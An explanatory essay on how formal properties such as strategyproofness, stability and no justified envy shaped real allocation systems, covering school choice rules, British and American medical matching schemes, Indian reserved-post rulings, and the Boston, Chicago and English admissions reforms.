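# When formal guarantees mattered in real allocation systems, and what AI preference aggregation can learn from them

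## Allocation rules and the properties proved about them

An allocation rule, which economists also call a mechanism, is a fixed procedure that uses people's reported preferences to assign scarce things, such as school places, hospital jobs, university rooms or seats on a course. Many rules also use priorities, which are an institution's ranking of applicants by test score, distance from home, siblings already enrolled or a lottery number. Most markets use prices to decide who gets what, but societies use allocation rules where they do not want to charge, as with state schools, or forbid sales, as with human organs.

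One of the simplest rules is random serial dictatorship, which many universities use to assign student rooms. A lottery puts people in order, and each in turn takes whatever they want from what is left. School districts cannot simply copy this rule. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez's *School Choice* (2003) explains that state and local laws often give a child priority at a sibling's school or one near home. A child can therefore have the highest priority at one school and the lowest at another, which a single lottery order cannot represent.

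Economists and computer scientists study allocation rules by proving properties of them. A proved property, or axiom, is a guarantee because it holds for every input the model allows. In the interview *William Thomson* (Chun and Chambers, 2021), the economist describes axioms as mathematical statements of the reasons for caring about a rule. For him, the aim is to find which lists of properties one rule can satisfy together and which no rule can. Choosing among the possible lists takes a value judgment, which he would leave to the policy maker, the judge or the school administrator.

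A district cannot tell from one year's assignment whether its rule rewards families for listing schools cautiously, because officials see only what families report. If 80 per cent of families get the school they listed first, half of them may still have listed a safe school because they feared ending up with a bad one. The district would have to compare what the same family would receive for different lists. *The probability of satisfying axioms* (Bardier, 2025) uses Thomson's terms "punctual" for axioms that apply to each outcome separately and "relational" for axioms that compare the outcomes of different inputs. A district also has to commit to a rule before it sees any lists, because keeping its discretion invites disputes. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez cite a Mississippi ruling against a district that had refused a transfer under an unwritten policy.

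### What the properties require

A rule is strategyproof if no participant can get a better result by misreporting preferences. *TTC Domains* (2025) gives the formal definition. Write P for everyone's preferences and φᵢ(P) for what the rule φ gives to person i. The rule is strategyproof if there is no P, no person i and no false report P′ᵢ such that i prefers φᵢ(P′ᵢ, P₋ᵢ) to φᵢ(P), where P₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's reports. Because this holds for every P, participants can safely report their true preferences without guessing what others will report. Strategyproofness is a demanding relational axiom, and a rule that fails it may still be hard to exploit, as Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez point out.

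An assignment is Pareto efficient if no other assignment makes someone better off and no one worse off. In school choice, only students' welfare counts, because the theory treats schools as resources. Pareto efficiency does not require fairness, since giving everything to one person who wants it all is Pareto efficient.

Fairness here depends on priorities. A student has justified envy if she prefers another student's place to her own and has higher priority for it. Stability is broader. An assignment is stable if no person and institution would both rather be matched to each other than keep what they have. *Allocating Students to Schools* (Che, Grenet and He, 2025) divides stability in school assignment into three conditions: no student gets a school she finds worse than no place at all, no school that a student would prefer to her own has an empty seat, and no one has justified envy. Without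 the second condition, an assignment that left every seat empty would count as stable, because no one would have justified envy. *Stability vs. no justified envy* (Romm, Roth and Shorrer) shows that a stable assignment can contain justified envy when schools have more complicated preferences over groups of students, although many writers treat stability and the absence of justified envy as synonyms.

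An assignment is envy-free if no one prefers another person's bundle to their own. Unlike justified envy, which counts only the complaints that the institution's own ranking supports, this definition does not depend on priorities. Envy-freeness is usually impossible with school places, since if two children want the last seat, the one who misses out envies the other. It is better suited to dividing several goods, or goods and money. Even there it can be impossible when there are too few items, so researchers often settle for envy-freeness up to one good (EF1), which requires that any envy would vanish if one item were removed from the other person's bundle. For example, if two sisters share three equally good books, one gets two and the other envies her. Removing one of those two books would end the envy, so the division is EF1.

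### Three rules, step by step

The Boston mechanism, also called immediate acceptance, is the most literal way to honour first choices.

1. Each school looks only at the students who listed it first and admits them in priority order until it has no seats or no such students left. These admissions are final.
2. Each school with seats left looks at the remaining students who listed it second and admits them in the same way.
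3. The process goes on through third and later choices.

A student with the highest priority at a school can still miss out on a place if the school fills with students who ranked it higher than she did. Ranking schools honestly can therefore get her a worse school than ranking them strategically would.

Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, changes one thing: admissions stay provisional until the end.

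1. Each student applies to her first choice. Each school holds its highest-priority applicants, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest.
2. Each rejected student applies to her next choice. Each school compares the new applicants with the ones it is holding, keeps the highest-priority students among them all, and rejects the rest, including some it held a moment ago.
3. When a round produces no rejections, the provisional places become final.

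A student who applies to a school in the fourth round competes on the same terms as one who applied in the first, so she loses no priority there by trying schools she prefers before it. The rule is strategyproof for students and always stable. Gale and Shapley also proved that every student likes its result at least as well as any other stable assignment. Sönmez (2023) reports in *Minimalist Market Design* that later work showed no other rule is both stable and strategyproof, so a district that requires both properties has to use this one.

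Top trading cycles, which Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez adapted to schools from an idea of Gale's, treats priorities as something students can trade.

1. Each student points to her favourite school, and each school points to the student with the highest priority there. Somewhere the arrows must form a closed loop, because the numbers of students and schools are finite.
2. Every student in a loop gets the school she points to and leaves. The school loses one seat, and leaves too if that was its last.
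3. The remaining students and schools point again, until every student has a place.

This rule is Pareto efficient and strategyproof. A student always points to her favorite school among those still available, so any school she prefers to her final place filled up before she left. The loops that filled it did not include her, and she could not have broken them by pointing elsewhere. If every school ranks students in the same order, the rule becomes a serial dictatorship.

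### Three students and three schools

A small example, which Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez credit to Alvin Roth, shows how these rules differ. Three schools have one seat each, and names replace the original symbols.

| Student | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | South | North | West |
| Ben | North | South | West |
| Cara | North | South | West |

| School | Highest priority | Next | Lowest |
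|---|---|---|---|
| North | Ann | Cara | Ben |
| South | Ben | Ann | Cara |
| West | Ben | Ann | Cara |

Under deferred acceptance, Ann applies to South, while Ben and Cara apply to North. North holds Cara and rejects Ben. Ben then applies to South, where he outranks Ann, so South drops her. Ann applies to North, where she outranks Cara, so North drops Cara. Cara applies to South, which keeps Ben, so she ends up at West. This leaves Ann at North, Ben at South and Cara at West, and no one has a first choice. Ann and Ben would both prefer to swap, which would not affect Cara. Her application to North started the chain of rejections that gave Ann and Ben their second choices, but it did not get her a better place.

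Top trading cycles makes that swap at once. Ann points to South, South points to Ben, Ben points to North, and North points to Ann. This completes a cycle, so Ann gets South and Ben gets North. Cara takes West. The result is efficient, but Cara now has justified envy because she prefers North to West and has higher priority at North than Ben does.

The stable assignment has four cases of one student preferring another's place (Ann and Ben envy each other, and Cara envies both), none justified by priorities. The efficient assignment has only two, both Cara's, but one is justified.

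This example proves that no rule can guarantee both stability and Pareto efficiency, since a guarantee must hold for every input. Ann has the highest priority at North, so a stable assignment must give her North or South, the only school she likes better. Ben has the highest priority at South, so he must get South or North, which leaves West for Cara. If Ben gets North, Cara has justified envy. The only stable assignment therefore gives North to Ann and South to Ben, but it is not Pareto efficient because both would prefer to swap and Cara would still have West.

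The Boston mechanism treats participants worse in this example. Ann gets South and Cara gets North in the first round, and both assignments are final. Ben's second choice, South, is then full, so he is assigned to West even though he had the highest priority at South. He would have got South if he had listed it first.

| Rule | Strategyproof | No justified envy | Pareto efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
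| Deferred acceptance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | No | Yes |
| Boston mechanism | No | No | Only if reports are honest |

The source of the priorities determines which gap is easier to accept. Sönmez argues that a student who has spent years preparing for an entrance exam has a serious complaint when someone with a lower score takes her place. He considered strict enforcement less essential when the priority came from a home address or a lottery draw, though he later conceded that he might have underestimated how much it mattered to American districts.

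### What each guarantee assumes

Each of these proofs depends on assumptions about who the participants are, what they may report and what they care about. If any of these assumptions fails in a real system, the guarantee may not hold, even though the theorem is still correct.

In the school choice model, strategyproofness protects only students, because they are the only participants. It offers no assurance about a school that hides seats or misreports its own ranking. The guarantee also depends on students being the ones who apply. If schools make the offers in deferred acceptance, the result is still stable, but it is the stable assignment that students like least, and a student can sometimes gain by misreporting. University housing had a related problem with participants who already held rooms. Random serial dictatorship is strategyproof and efficient among students who hold no room.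 Several universities, including Duke and Harvard, extended it to existing tenants by letting each one either keep the room or give it up and join the lottery. As Sönmez explains, a tenant who joins may get a worse room, so many keep the one they have, and trades that would have helped everyone never happen.

The proof that students do best by ranking schools honestly under deferred acceptance also assumes that they can rank every school. If the form has room for only three, a student who honestly lists three very popular schools may be rejected by all of them, and would have done better to replace one with a safer school.

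The models also assume that a student cares only about her own place, so they don't cover a family that wants twins at the same school or a child who wants to follow friends. Ranked lists also don't show how strongly a student prefers one school to another. Che and colleagues note that when a lottery decides who gets into an oversubscribed school, a child who barely prefers it can win a place over one who badly wants it, and that a Pareto efficient result can contain many such cases.

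A rule also either satisfies an axiom or fails it, so a rule that violates the axiom on one input in a million fails just like one that violates it on half of them. Bardier proposes measuring the probability that a rule satisfies an axiom, or several at once, so that designers can compare rules that all fail. This requires a new assumption about how likely each set of preferences is.

### Decisive, ignored or misleading

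A proof cannot show what effect a guarantee had once a rule was in use, which is a historical question. Thomson, in the interview with Chun and Chambers, thought that some of theorists' worries might hardly trouble anyone in practice, and that people might care a great deal about rare problems that theorists had dismissed. The effect of a guarantee can also differ from place to place, so it has to be judged case by case.

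A guarantee was decisive if it changed which rule an institution used or what people got. The best evidence is an official record of why an institution changed its rule. Boston's school officials, for example, wrote in 2005 that their old process forced families to strategize. Sönmez warns against crediting a reform to research that its designers published afterwards. He lists what triggered each of a long series of reforms, but he took part in several of them, and the officials' own words deserve more weight than a designer's account. Where nobody recorded a reason, researchers can estimate families' preferences, rerun the applications under another rule, and count how many children would have gone to a different school.

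A guarantee was ignored if it did not affect decisions. Officials may have known about the property and disregarded it, as Turkey's university placement office did in the late 1990s. When the office answered Sönmez's criticisms, it did not mention strategyproofness, and it reported that his preferred rule would have given the same result on that year's data. Identical results like these are good evidence that a property made little difference to what people got. Officials' silence about a property is weaker evidence, because they cannot consider a property that no one has described to them.

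A guarantee was misleading if it held as proved but led people to a false conclusion or a worse rule. This is the hardest verdict to support because it requires evidence both of what people concluded from the guarantee and that they were wrong. Data on outcomes can show that they were wrong. So can laboratory experiments, where researchers know subjects' true preferences, which school districts never observe, because they pay subjects more for some places than for others. The stakes in a laboratory are small, so mistakes found there need confirmation from real applications. Analysts and applicants can both make the mistake of treating every list submitted under a strategyproof rule as an honest ranking. The theorem proves only that a false list cannot help the person who submits it, and people may submit one anyway.

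## Stability and respect for priorities in job matching

When a match is unstable, some participants prefer each other to their assigned matches. A school district can usually stop such a student and school from pairing up, but an employer and an applicant in a labour market can contact each other and agree on a job. The markets for new doctors in the United States and Britain therefore offer good evidence on whether stability predicts which systems last.

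### How American hospitals came to a central match

*A Natural Experiment in the Organization of Entry Level Labor Markets* (Roth, 1991) describes how American hospitals competed for medical students by hiring them earlier and earlier. By 1944 they were making appointments two years before the job began. Medical schools imposed a later common date in 1945, but students then began to delay their answers to offers. A student with an offer from her third choice and a place on the waiting list at her second would wait as long as she could, while the hospital waiting for her answer risked losing its next candidates. Hospitals pressed for shorter deadlines, and by 1949 they thought even twelve hours too long. Some students accepted one job and then backed out when a better one came up.

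The hospitals and medical schools moved to a central match in 1952. Students and hospitals still interviewed each other, then each sent a ranked list to a clearinghouse, which assigned students to hospitals. Nobody had to take part or accept the result, yet about 95 per cent of American graduates entered the match and took the job it gave them. The clearinghouse's procedure was in effect deferred acceptance with hospitals making the offers, so its results were stable. The organisers cannot have chosen it because it was stable, since Gale and Shapley did not define stability until 1962.

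Stability still explains why people stayed in the match. In a stable match, if a student calls a hospital she prefers to her own, it will turn her down because it has already filled its posts with people it ranks above her. After an unstable match, some of these calls would succeed, and a student who expected that would have less reason to wait for the match. This argument applies to the preferences people submit, and medical applicants sometimes misstate theirs. The American record also fits a simpler explanation, that any central match would have ended the chaos. Roth used evidence from Britain to distinguish between the two explanations.

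### Seven British schemes

British regions had the same problem in the 1960s, when consultants, the senior doctors who hired new graduates, were promising jobs to students years in advance. After a Royal Commission reported on it, more than a dozen schemes appeared that followed the American model but used different rules. Roth obtained exact descriptions of seven of them.

| Scheme | How it combined the two sides' rankings | Stable | Position when Roth wrote |
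|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, 1966 | Multiplied the two ranks; ties favoured consultants | No | Failed repeatedly; ended about 1981 |
| Newcastle, 1967 | Multiplied the two ranks; ties at first favoured students | No | Ended 1981 |
| Edinburgh, 1967 | Went by consultants' ranks, then students' | No | Gone by about 1969 |
| Edinburgh, about 1969 | Deferred acceptance | Yes | In use |
| Cardiff, about 1971 | Deferred acceptance | Yes, with rare exceptions in some years | In use |
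| London Hospital, 1973 | Gave points for ranks and maximised the total | No | In use |
| Cambridge, 1978 | Maximised points, with consultants' grades counting first | No | In use |

Newcastle and Birmingham filled posts in order of the product of the two ranks, lowest first. A student and consultant who ranked each other first had a product of 1, so they were certain to be matched. Suppose a consultant's top three students have made private deals with other consultants, and his fourth choice's top three consultants have made private deals with other students. The consultant and his fourth choice are now each other's best remaining option, but they rank each other fourth, so their product is 16. If the consultant's fifteenth choice ranks him first, that pair has a product of 15 and is considered first. The consultant and his fourth choice could have guaranteed their match by agreeing beforehand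 to rank each other first. Each private deal therefore made it riskier for others not to make one.

Doctors in both cities learned this. The dean at Newcastle told Roth that, shortly before the scheme closed, in up to 80 per cent of cases the computer only recorded a first preference. Consultants who kept to the rules often had nobody to appoint, even though the match was the only official route to a job in the region.

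Under deferred acceptance, an applicant and an employer can also guarantee that they are matched by ranking each other first, but they cannot both gain by doing so. If both preferred each other to the matches they would get by ranking honestly, honest lists would already have matched them.

The dean also attributed Newcastle's failure to a surplus of posts. The region had 202 posts and at most 130 graduates a year, so consultants in outlying hospitals were anxious to fill their jobs quickly. But Cardiff also regularly had more posts than local graduates, and its match lasted. Edinburgh is the closest comparison because it tried an unstable rule and then a stable one, though Roth could learn least about why its first scheme ended.

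The London Hospital and Cambridge schemes are the exceptions. London gave 20 points for a first choice, 14 for a second and 9 for a third, added the points from both sides' rankings, and picked the match with the highest total. A student and consultant who ranked each other first earned 40 points. If the remaining student and consultant ranked each other third, they added 18, for a total of 58. But if swapping partners produced two pairs that each combined a first choice with a second, the total would be 68, and London's rule would separate the pair who had ranked each other first. A private agreement to list each other first therefore didn't guarantee a match, which made such deals less attractive than in Newcastle.

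Roth offers two further explanations. First, each scheme served the graduates of a single medical school with about 100 students a year, where everyone knew everyone, and a London official told him that refusing an allotted post would be "pretty bad form". Second, participants may have adjusted their lists until the results were close to stable. About 70 per cent of London's matches were between people who had listed each other first, which fits the second explanation, but Roth did not have the lists to test it.

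British graduates needed two posts, one medical and one surgical. Roth proves that in such a market even a stable match can be inefficient, because a group of several students and consultants might all gain by trading posts. The Edinburgh and Cardiff schemes survived despite this weakness. A student and a consultant can discover in one conversation that they would prefer each other, but a group of four or more would need to know a lot about one another's preferences. Whether people can find an instability and act on it seems to matter more than whether one exists.

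Both of Roth's stable schemes lasted, and three of his five unstable ones failed. The sample is small and limited to schemes whose rules he could reconstruct, and the regions differed in many ways besides their rules.

### A laboratory test

To remove those differences, Kagel and Roth, in *The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets* (2000), built small labour markets in a laboratory. Each had six firms and six workers, played by paid volunteers. Half of each side were "high productivity" and half "low". A high partner was worth about $15 and a low one about $5, with small individual differences so that people had different favourites. Hiring took place over three periods. Matching cost each partner $2 in the first period, $1 in the second and nothing in the third. A firm could make only one offer per period, so if everyone waited until the third, some firms would lose out to rivals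 and have no time to try again.

The volunteers played ten markets without a clearinghouse, and early hiring grew. Kagel and Roth then ran fifteen more markets with a central match in the last period of each. Three groups used Newcastle's rule and three used deferred acceptance, with identical instructions. The total cost of early hiring averaged $7.74 a market in the last five markets before the change. In the last five markets of the experiment, it was $6.14 under Newcastle's rule and $1.74 under deferred acceptance.

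The difference came from the high-productivity players. Under Newcastle's rule, 14 per cent of them ended up with low-productivity partners, against about 3 per cent under deferred acceptance, so under Newcastle's rule they had good reason to pay a dollar or two to settle early. The change under deferred acceptance was gradual. Most players at first kept trying to hire early, but those who failed entered the central match, did well there, and became more willing to wait.

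Kagel and Roth had earlier run five sessions in which a match between two high players paid $5 less, so getting a low partner cost a high player about $5 instead of about $10. Early hiring by high players then fell by about half under both rules, and the difference between the rules did not appear. The experiment reproduced the British pattern only when a bad match was expensive compared with hiring early, so stability's advantage depends on how much people lose from a bad match.

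### Congestion, timing and the stable matches that failed

Stability may not explain these facts. Employers began hiring early because they had too little time to make a second offer after a refusal, a problem economists call congestion. A central match removes congestion by working through all the offers at once, so perhaps people valued the match for that reason.

The market for American clinical psychologists shows that congestion can undermine rules that would produce a stable match given enough time. Until the late 1990s, the market operated by telephone on a single day, with rules very close to deferred acceptance. There was too little time to finish the calls, so employers pressed candidates to commit before the day began. In Britain, an early attempt to standardise the timing of offers did not help either, and only squeezed a year's difficulties into a shorter period.

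All the central matches removed congestion, so congestion cannot explain why some lasted and others did not. It explains why these markets needed a central match, while stability helps explain whether people stayed in it. The experiment separates the two causes. Low-productivity players mainly feared ending up with no partner, and they almost stopped hiring early under either rule. High-productivity players also feared a bad partner, and by the end most of them waited under the stable rule but not under the other.

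Stability does not guarantee that a match will last. Vancouver law firms left a stable match in 1995, and the dental specialty of periodontics left one in 1997, while neighbouring fields kept theirs. American gastroenterologists had a match from 1986 until the late 1990s, when it collapsed after an unexpected fall in demand for new specialists. In *The Collapse of a Medical Labor Clearinghouse*, McKinney, Niederle and Roth recreated such falls in the laboratory and found that the match broke down only when employers could detect the fall before workers did. In *The Effects of a Centralized Clearinghouse on Job Placement*, Niederle and Roth found that after the collapse, gastroenterology contracts came earlier each year, often with offers that expired quickly, and hiring became more local.

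Stability therefore helps predict whether a match will survive, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for survival. It was decisive, in the sense used here, in Newcastle and Birmingham, where participants gained from private deals because the matches were unstable, and those deals destroyed the matches.

### Couples

By the 1970s, enough women were graduating from American medical schools that couples were looking for two jobs in the same city. The match did not let them rank pairs of jobs until 1983, and many couples left the match to find jobs on their own. This is further evidence that stability matters, because the match was most likely to be unstable for the people who left.

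Letting couples rank pairs does not fully solve the problem, because a stable match may not exist. Suppose City and Lakeside hospitals have one post each. Dan and Eve are a couple who will accept posts only if Dan goes to City and Eve goes to Lakeside. Fay is single and prefers City to Lakeside. City ranks Dan above Fay, and Lakeside ranks Fay above Eve.

1. If the couple have the two posts, Fay has nothing, so she and Lakeside would both gain if she replaced Eve.
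2. If Fay is at Lakeside, Dan will not work at City without Eve. City's post is empty, and Fay would rather have it.
3. If Fay is at City, Lakeside's post is empty. City prefers Dan and Lakeside will take Eve, so the couple move in and the cycle starts again.

Drummond, Perrault and Bacchus (2015) note that finding a stable match with couples is also NP-complete, which means no known method works quickly on every input.

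In 1995 the American match's board commissioned a new procedure, after students and their supporters questioned whether the old one favoured hospitals. Roth and Peranson (1999) describe the result in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*. Applicants enter one at a time and work down their lists, sometimes displacing others, who then work down theirs. If one member of a couple loses a post, the other has to give up theirs too, which leaves a vacancy at a hospital that may have turned away someone it would now accept. The procedure therefore lets applicants who would prefer that post try again. It also checks for endless loops like the one above. Couples enter after single applicants because this order produced the fewest loops in trials.

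The match had more than 20,000 applicants a year, about 4 per cent of them in couples. Roth and Peranson ran several versions of their procedure on the real lists from 1993, 1994 and 1995, and every run found a stable match. The order in which applicants entered affected at most 12 people out of 22,937. Switching from the old procedure to the new one, in which applicants propose, would have changed the results of about one applicant in a thousand.

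Kojima, Pathak and Roth (2013), in *Matching with Couples*, explain why failures are rare. They prove that the chance of a stable match approaches certainty as a market grows, provided that the number of couples grows slowly enough and applicants' lists stay short compared with the number of employers. An applicant who loses a post in a large market will probably find another without disturbing the couple who displaced her. In simulations with at least 2,000 posts, where the number of couples was the square root of the number of posts, a stable match existed at least 96 per cent of the time. A variant of the Roth–Peranson procedure found a stable match in all nine years of data from the psychologists' match, which had replaced their telephone day. More than 40 clearinghouses have used the Roth–Peranson design, and its co-designer reported only a few failures in a decade across several dozen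 annual markets.

The impossibility proof needs only one set of preference lists with no stable matching, and real lists have very rarely been like that. An organiser who gave up on stability because no rule could guarantee it would have deprived doctors of stable matchings they could have had every year. This record depends on couples being few and on applicants ranking only the places where they have interviewed, so a market in which most people applied in pairs could not rely on it.

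### Reserved posts in India

Applicants for government jobs in India cannot make private deals with a police force that hires from a ranked list. When the rule gives a post to someone with a weaker claim, the applicants who were passed over go to court. School systems sometimes choose to put priorities ahead of efficiency, as New Orleans did when it replaced top trading cycles with deferred acceptance, but India's Supreme Court has made respecting priorities a legal duty.

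Indian recruiters rank applicants by score and fill "open" posts, for which everyone may compete. They also set posts aside for the Scheduled Castes, the Scheduled Tribes and the Other Backward Classes (OBC), groups that have suffered discrimination because of their caste or tribe. A member of one of these groups who earns an open post on score does not use up a reserved one. The open posts and each group's reserved posts may also include a minimum number for women or for people with disabilities. Applicants outside the three groups belong to the "general" category.

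Sönmez traces a flaw in this system to a 1995 Supreme Court judgment on how to combine the two kinds of reservation. Recruiters first filled the open posts by score and then the reserved ones. If too few women had open posts, recruiters replaced the lowest-scoring men there with women, but only from the general category. Suppose there are three open posts, at least one of them for a woman, and one OBC post.

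| Applicant | Category | Score | 1995 rule | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arun | General, man | 95 | Open post | Open post |
| Vijay | General, man | 92 | Open post | Open post |
| Mohan | General, man | 90 | None | None |
| Farhan | OBC, man | 88 | OBC post | OBC post |
| Devi | OBC, woman | 85 | None | Open post |
| Esha | General, woman | 80 | Open post | None |

Under the 1995 rule, Arun, Vijay and Mohan first get the open posts, and Farhan gets the OBC post. A woman then replaces Mohan. Devi has a higher score than Esha, but her OBC status bars her from taking his place, so Esha gets the job. Devi's envy is justified, since both women were eligible to compete for open posts and she outscored Esha. She would have got the job if she had not declared that she belonged to a disadvantaged group. The corrected rule gives the women's post to the highest-scoring woman from any category,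 fills the other open posts by score, and then fills the OBC post.

A case of this kind arose over police constables in Uttar Pradesh, where the state barred women in the reserved categories from the open posts for women (Puneeth, *Supreme Court strikes down policy of excluding the reserved community from competing*). Sonam Tomar, an OBC applicant, had scored 276.5949 (Lalit 2020, *Saurav Yadav v. State of Uttar Pradesh*), above the cut-off of 274.8928 for general-category women (LawText 2020). The Supreme Court ordered the state to select OBC women who had scored above that cut-off. Reeta Rani, a Scheduled Caste applicant, had scored 233.1908, well below it.

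Sönmez reads the judgment as prohibiting justified envy in any selection and endorsing the corrected rule. By then, the old rule had caused 25 years of lawsuits and disrupted recruitment. He and Bumin Yenmez had described the same flaw and remedy in 2019, but he presents the ruling as confirming their analysis, not resulting from it. The requirement of no justified envy was decisive here because it changed both the rule and who got the jobs. Courts have continued to apply the principle. A Madhya Pradesh High Court order (2022) relies on *Saurav Yadav* for the entitlement of reserved-category candidates to open posts.

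## Strategyproofness as a reason to replace a rule

A British doctor in an unstable match could arrange a better job by telephone, and a rejected police applicant in India could go to court. But a family that loses a school place because it listed schools in the wrong order may never learn why. Complaints about manipulable school rules came instead from reporters, parents who compared experiences, and officials who looked at their own data.

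### Boston in 2005

Since 1999, Boston had used what is now called the Boston mechanism. In 2003 the *Boston Globe* reported economists' criticism of it, and school officials invited the critics to a meeting that October. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) recall in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* that the officials were willing to believe families were gaming the system but wanted to see evidence of it in Boston's own records, so they shared the data. A task force recommended top trading cycles in September 2004, but the officials preferred deferred acceptance, and the School Committee voted for it in the summer of 2005.

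The officials told the committee that the old process had turned assignment into a "high-stakes gamble for families". Superintendent Thomas Payzant wrote that the most compelling argument for a new algorithm was that families could list their true choices without hurting their chances. He added that a strategyproof algorithm "levels the playing field" by reducing the harm to parents who strategise badly or not at all. Sönmez believes this was the first time a policymaker had publicly argued for a rule because it was strategyproof. Economists had usually treated strategyproofness as a constraint that a designer must meet to learn what people want, whereas Payzant treated it as a matter of fairness. The officials also had a practical reason, since they used families' lists to judge which schools were popular, and false lists would mislead them.

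Strategyproofness was decisive in Boston's decision to replace its rule, but it gave the city no basis for choosing between the two candidates, because both were strategyproof. Officials rejected top trading cycles partly because it would let a child trade away a sibling priority, which the city gave so that brothers and sisters could attend the same school. They also worried that families would not see that they could safely rank schools honestly under it.

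### The equal-access argument

Payzant's argument has five steps:

1. The Boston mechanism rewards some families for listing schools in an order other than their true one.
2. Some families know this and act on it.
3. Other families do not, and some of their children lose places as a result.
4. A child's access to a public school should not depend on her parents' skill at filling in a form.
5. Under a strategyproof rule no list can do better than an honest one, so this skill loses its value.

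The rule rewards misreporting, and the district itself publicised this. In its 2004 school guide, it told parents to consider less popular schools if they wanted a better chance of getting their "first choice". The West Zone Parents Group, which had about 180 well-informed members and met before each admissions season, gave more specific advice. In its October 2003 minutes, the group recommended either listing an undersubscribed school first, or listing a popular school first and a less popular, "safe" one second.

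Harm to other families is harder to show, because researchers cannot see true preferences. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues looked for a mistake they could identify without knowing those preferences. If more students list a school first than it has seats, the school fills in the first round, so anyone who lists it second has wasted that choice. Of 15,135 students, 2,910 (19 per cent) listed two such schools as their top two choices. Of these, 782 (about 27 per cent) got no place at any school they had listed, and 63 of those 782 would have got a school on their list if they had left out the second oversubscribed one. That is a small number in a large district, but it is a minimum, because it counts only one mistake and one way of correcting it.

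The claim that parents' skill should not matter is a moral one, so data cannot settle it. It does not depend on whether the families who make mistakes are poor, though it would be stronger if they were. At a public hearing in June 2005, the leader of the West Zone group proposed instead keeping the algorithm and giving parents more resources so that they could make an informed choice. Whether information would be enough is an empirical question, and later evidence from New Haven provides an answer.

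### Honest and strategic families in a model

The group's opposition needs explaining, because if every family strategised well, the Boston mechanism would produce a stable assignment, and no stable assignment is better for any student than the one deferred acceptance produces. Pathak and Sönmez (2013), in *School Admissions Reform in Chicago and England*, point to their 2008 model, in which sincere families always list schools in their true order of preference and sophisticated families choose whichever list serves them best.

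In the example of Ann, Ben and Cara at the start, suppose Ben's family is sincere and the other two are sophisticated. The Boston mechanism gives Ann and Cara their first choices and leaves Ben at West, whereas deferred acceptance would have given him South, so the Boston mechanism benefits both sophisticated families at Ben's expense. If Ben's family learned to strategise, it would list South first, Ann's family would respond by listing North first, and all three children would end up where deferred acceptance puts them, so Ann's and Cara's families would lose their advantage.

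The general result is similar. When each sophisticated family responds as well as it can to everyone else's lists, the outcome is a stable assignment of an altered market, in which each sincere student has lower priority than all the sophisticated students at every school except her first choice. Every sophisticated student likes the best such outcome at least as well as her place under deferred acceptance. This comparison assumes that sophisticated families know one another's preferences and coordinate on that outcome.

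Some sincere students can get a better place under the Boston mechanism than under deferred acceptance, because a student who lists a school first moves ahead of a sincere student who lists it second, whatever their priorities. Much also depended on luck, since most Boston schools sorted applicants into a few broad classes, by siblings and walking distance, and drew lots within each class. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, prove that in large markets with coarse priorities of this kind, many sincere students can prefer the Boston mechanism and many sophisticated ones can prefer deferred acceptance, as well as the reverse. Payzant's phrase is therefore too strong as a prediction that honest families as a group will get better schools. But it is accurate about what families need to know, because under a strategyproof rule they can fill in the form well without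 guessing what anyone else will do.

### England's ban and Chicago's second form

Economists had pressed for the change in Boston, but as far as Pathak and Sönmez know, officials in England and Chicago acted without them. The English and Chicago cases are therefore better evidence that officials objected to gaming itself.

Many schools in England followed a "first preference first" principle, which ranked every child who listed the school first above every child who listed it second, whatever their other priorities. Other schools were called "equal preference" schools. Local authorities, the English equivalent of school districts, ran deferred acceptance with the priorities altered in this way. If every school followed the principle, the result was the Boston mechanism. The national School Admissions Code of 2007 banned the principle in more than 150 authorities. Alan Johnson, the education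 secretary, said the principle forced many parents to play an "admissions game" with their children's future.

Defenders of the old system could point out that more parents got their first preference where schools used it. A 2008 report for the government warned against taking this as a sign that parents were more satisfied, because the system pushed them to list schools that were not their real first choice.

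Chicago changed its rule in the middle of an admissions round. In the autumn of 2009, more than 14,000 children applied for 3,040 places at nine selective high schools, under a version of the Boston mechanism that let them list four schools. Before announcing the results, officials noticed that students with high test scores were missing out because of the order of their lists. For example, a student might have listed Northside first and Whitney Young second, two of the most competitive schools. If her score was too low for Northside, she would probably have missed Whitney Young too, because it would have filled up in the first round, even if she had outscored some of the students it admitted. The district asked every applicant to rank the schools again under a new rule, which took students in order of score and gave each their highest listed school with a seat left. Deferred acceptance works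 this way when every school ranks applicants in the same order. Under the new rule, that student could get Whitney Young without changing her list.

Huberman objected to justified envy as much as to manipulation. His new rule was not strategyproof either, because it still considered only four schools, so Pathak and Sönmez needed a way to compare two rules that are not strategyproof. They call one rule more manipulable than another if someone can gain by misreporting under the first in every situation where someone can under the second, and in at least one other situation. They prove that Chicago's old rule was more manipulable than the new one in this sense.

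Under the old rule, a student who lost a school to someone with a lower score could have got it by listing it first. Honest lists were therefore safe for everyone only if they produced a stable assignment. When all schools rank students by the same score, there is only one stable assignment. In it, each student, in order of score, takes the school she most prefers among those left. If someone can gain by misreporting under the new rule, this assignment must give some student a school below her true top four. The old rule also allowed only four choices, so it could not have produced the stable assignment from honest lists, and someone could have gained by misreporting there too.

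The evidence from England is less clear. Pathak and Sönmez extend their result to the first preference first rule, but Bonkoungou and Nesterov (2024), in *When Do Reforms Meet Fairness Concerns in School Admissions?*, report that in most English districts the rules did not become less manipulable after the ban. Most authorities had run a mixture of the two kinds of school, and nearly all limited families to a few choices both before and after the ban. Ministers gave gaming as the reason for the ban, but it is doubtful that the ban reduced it everywhere.

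### Exam scores in China and Taiwan, and service in the US Army

Mistakes in listing choices do more harm when a student's priority comes from years of study. Several Chinese provinces had used the Boston mechanism for university places since the 1980s. Bonkoungou and Nesterov cite an estimate that in 2003 more than 3 million students, half the annual intake, went to significantly worse colleges than their grades would have allowed. Sönmez describes the compromise that 28 of 31 provinces had adopted by 2012. Students list colleges in bands, for example three in the first band and five in the second. A college prefers anyone who put it in the first band to anyone who put it in the second, and ranks students within each band by exam score. This rule is the Boston mechanism if each band holds one college, and deferred acceptance if a single band holds the whole list.

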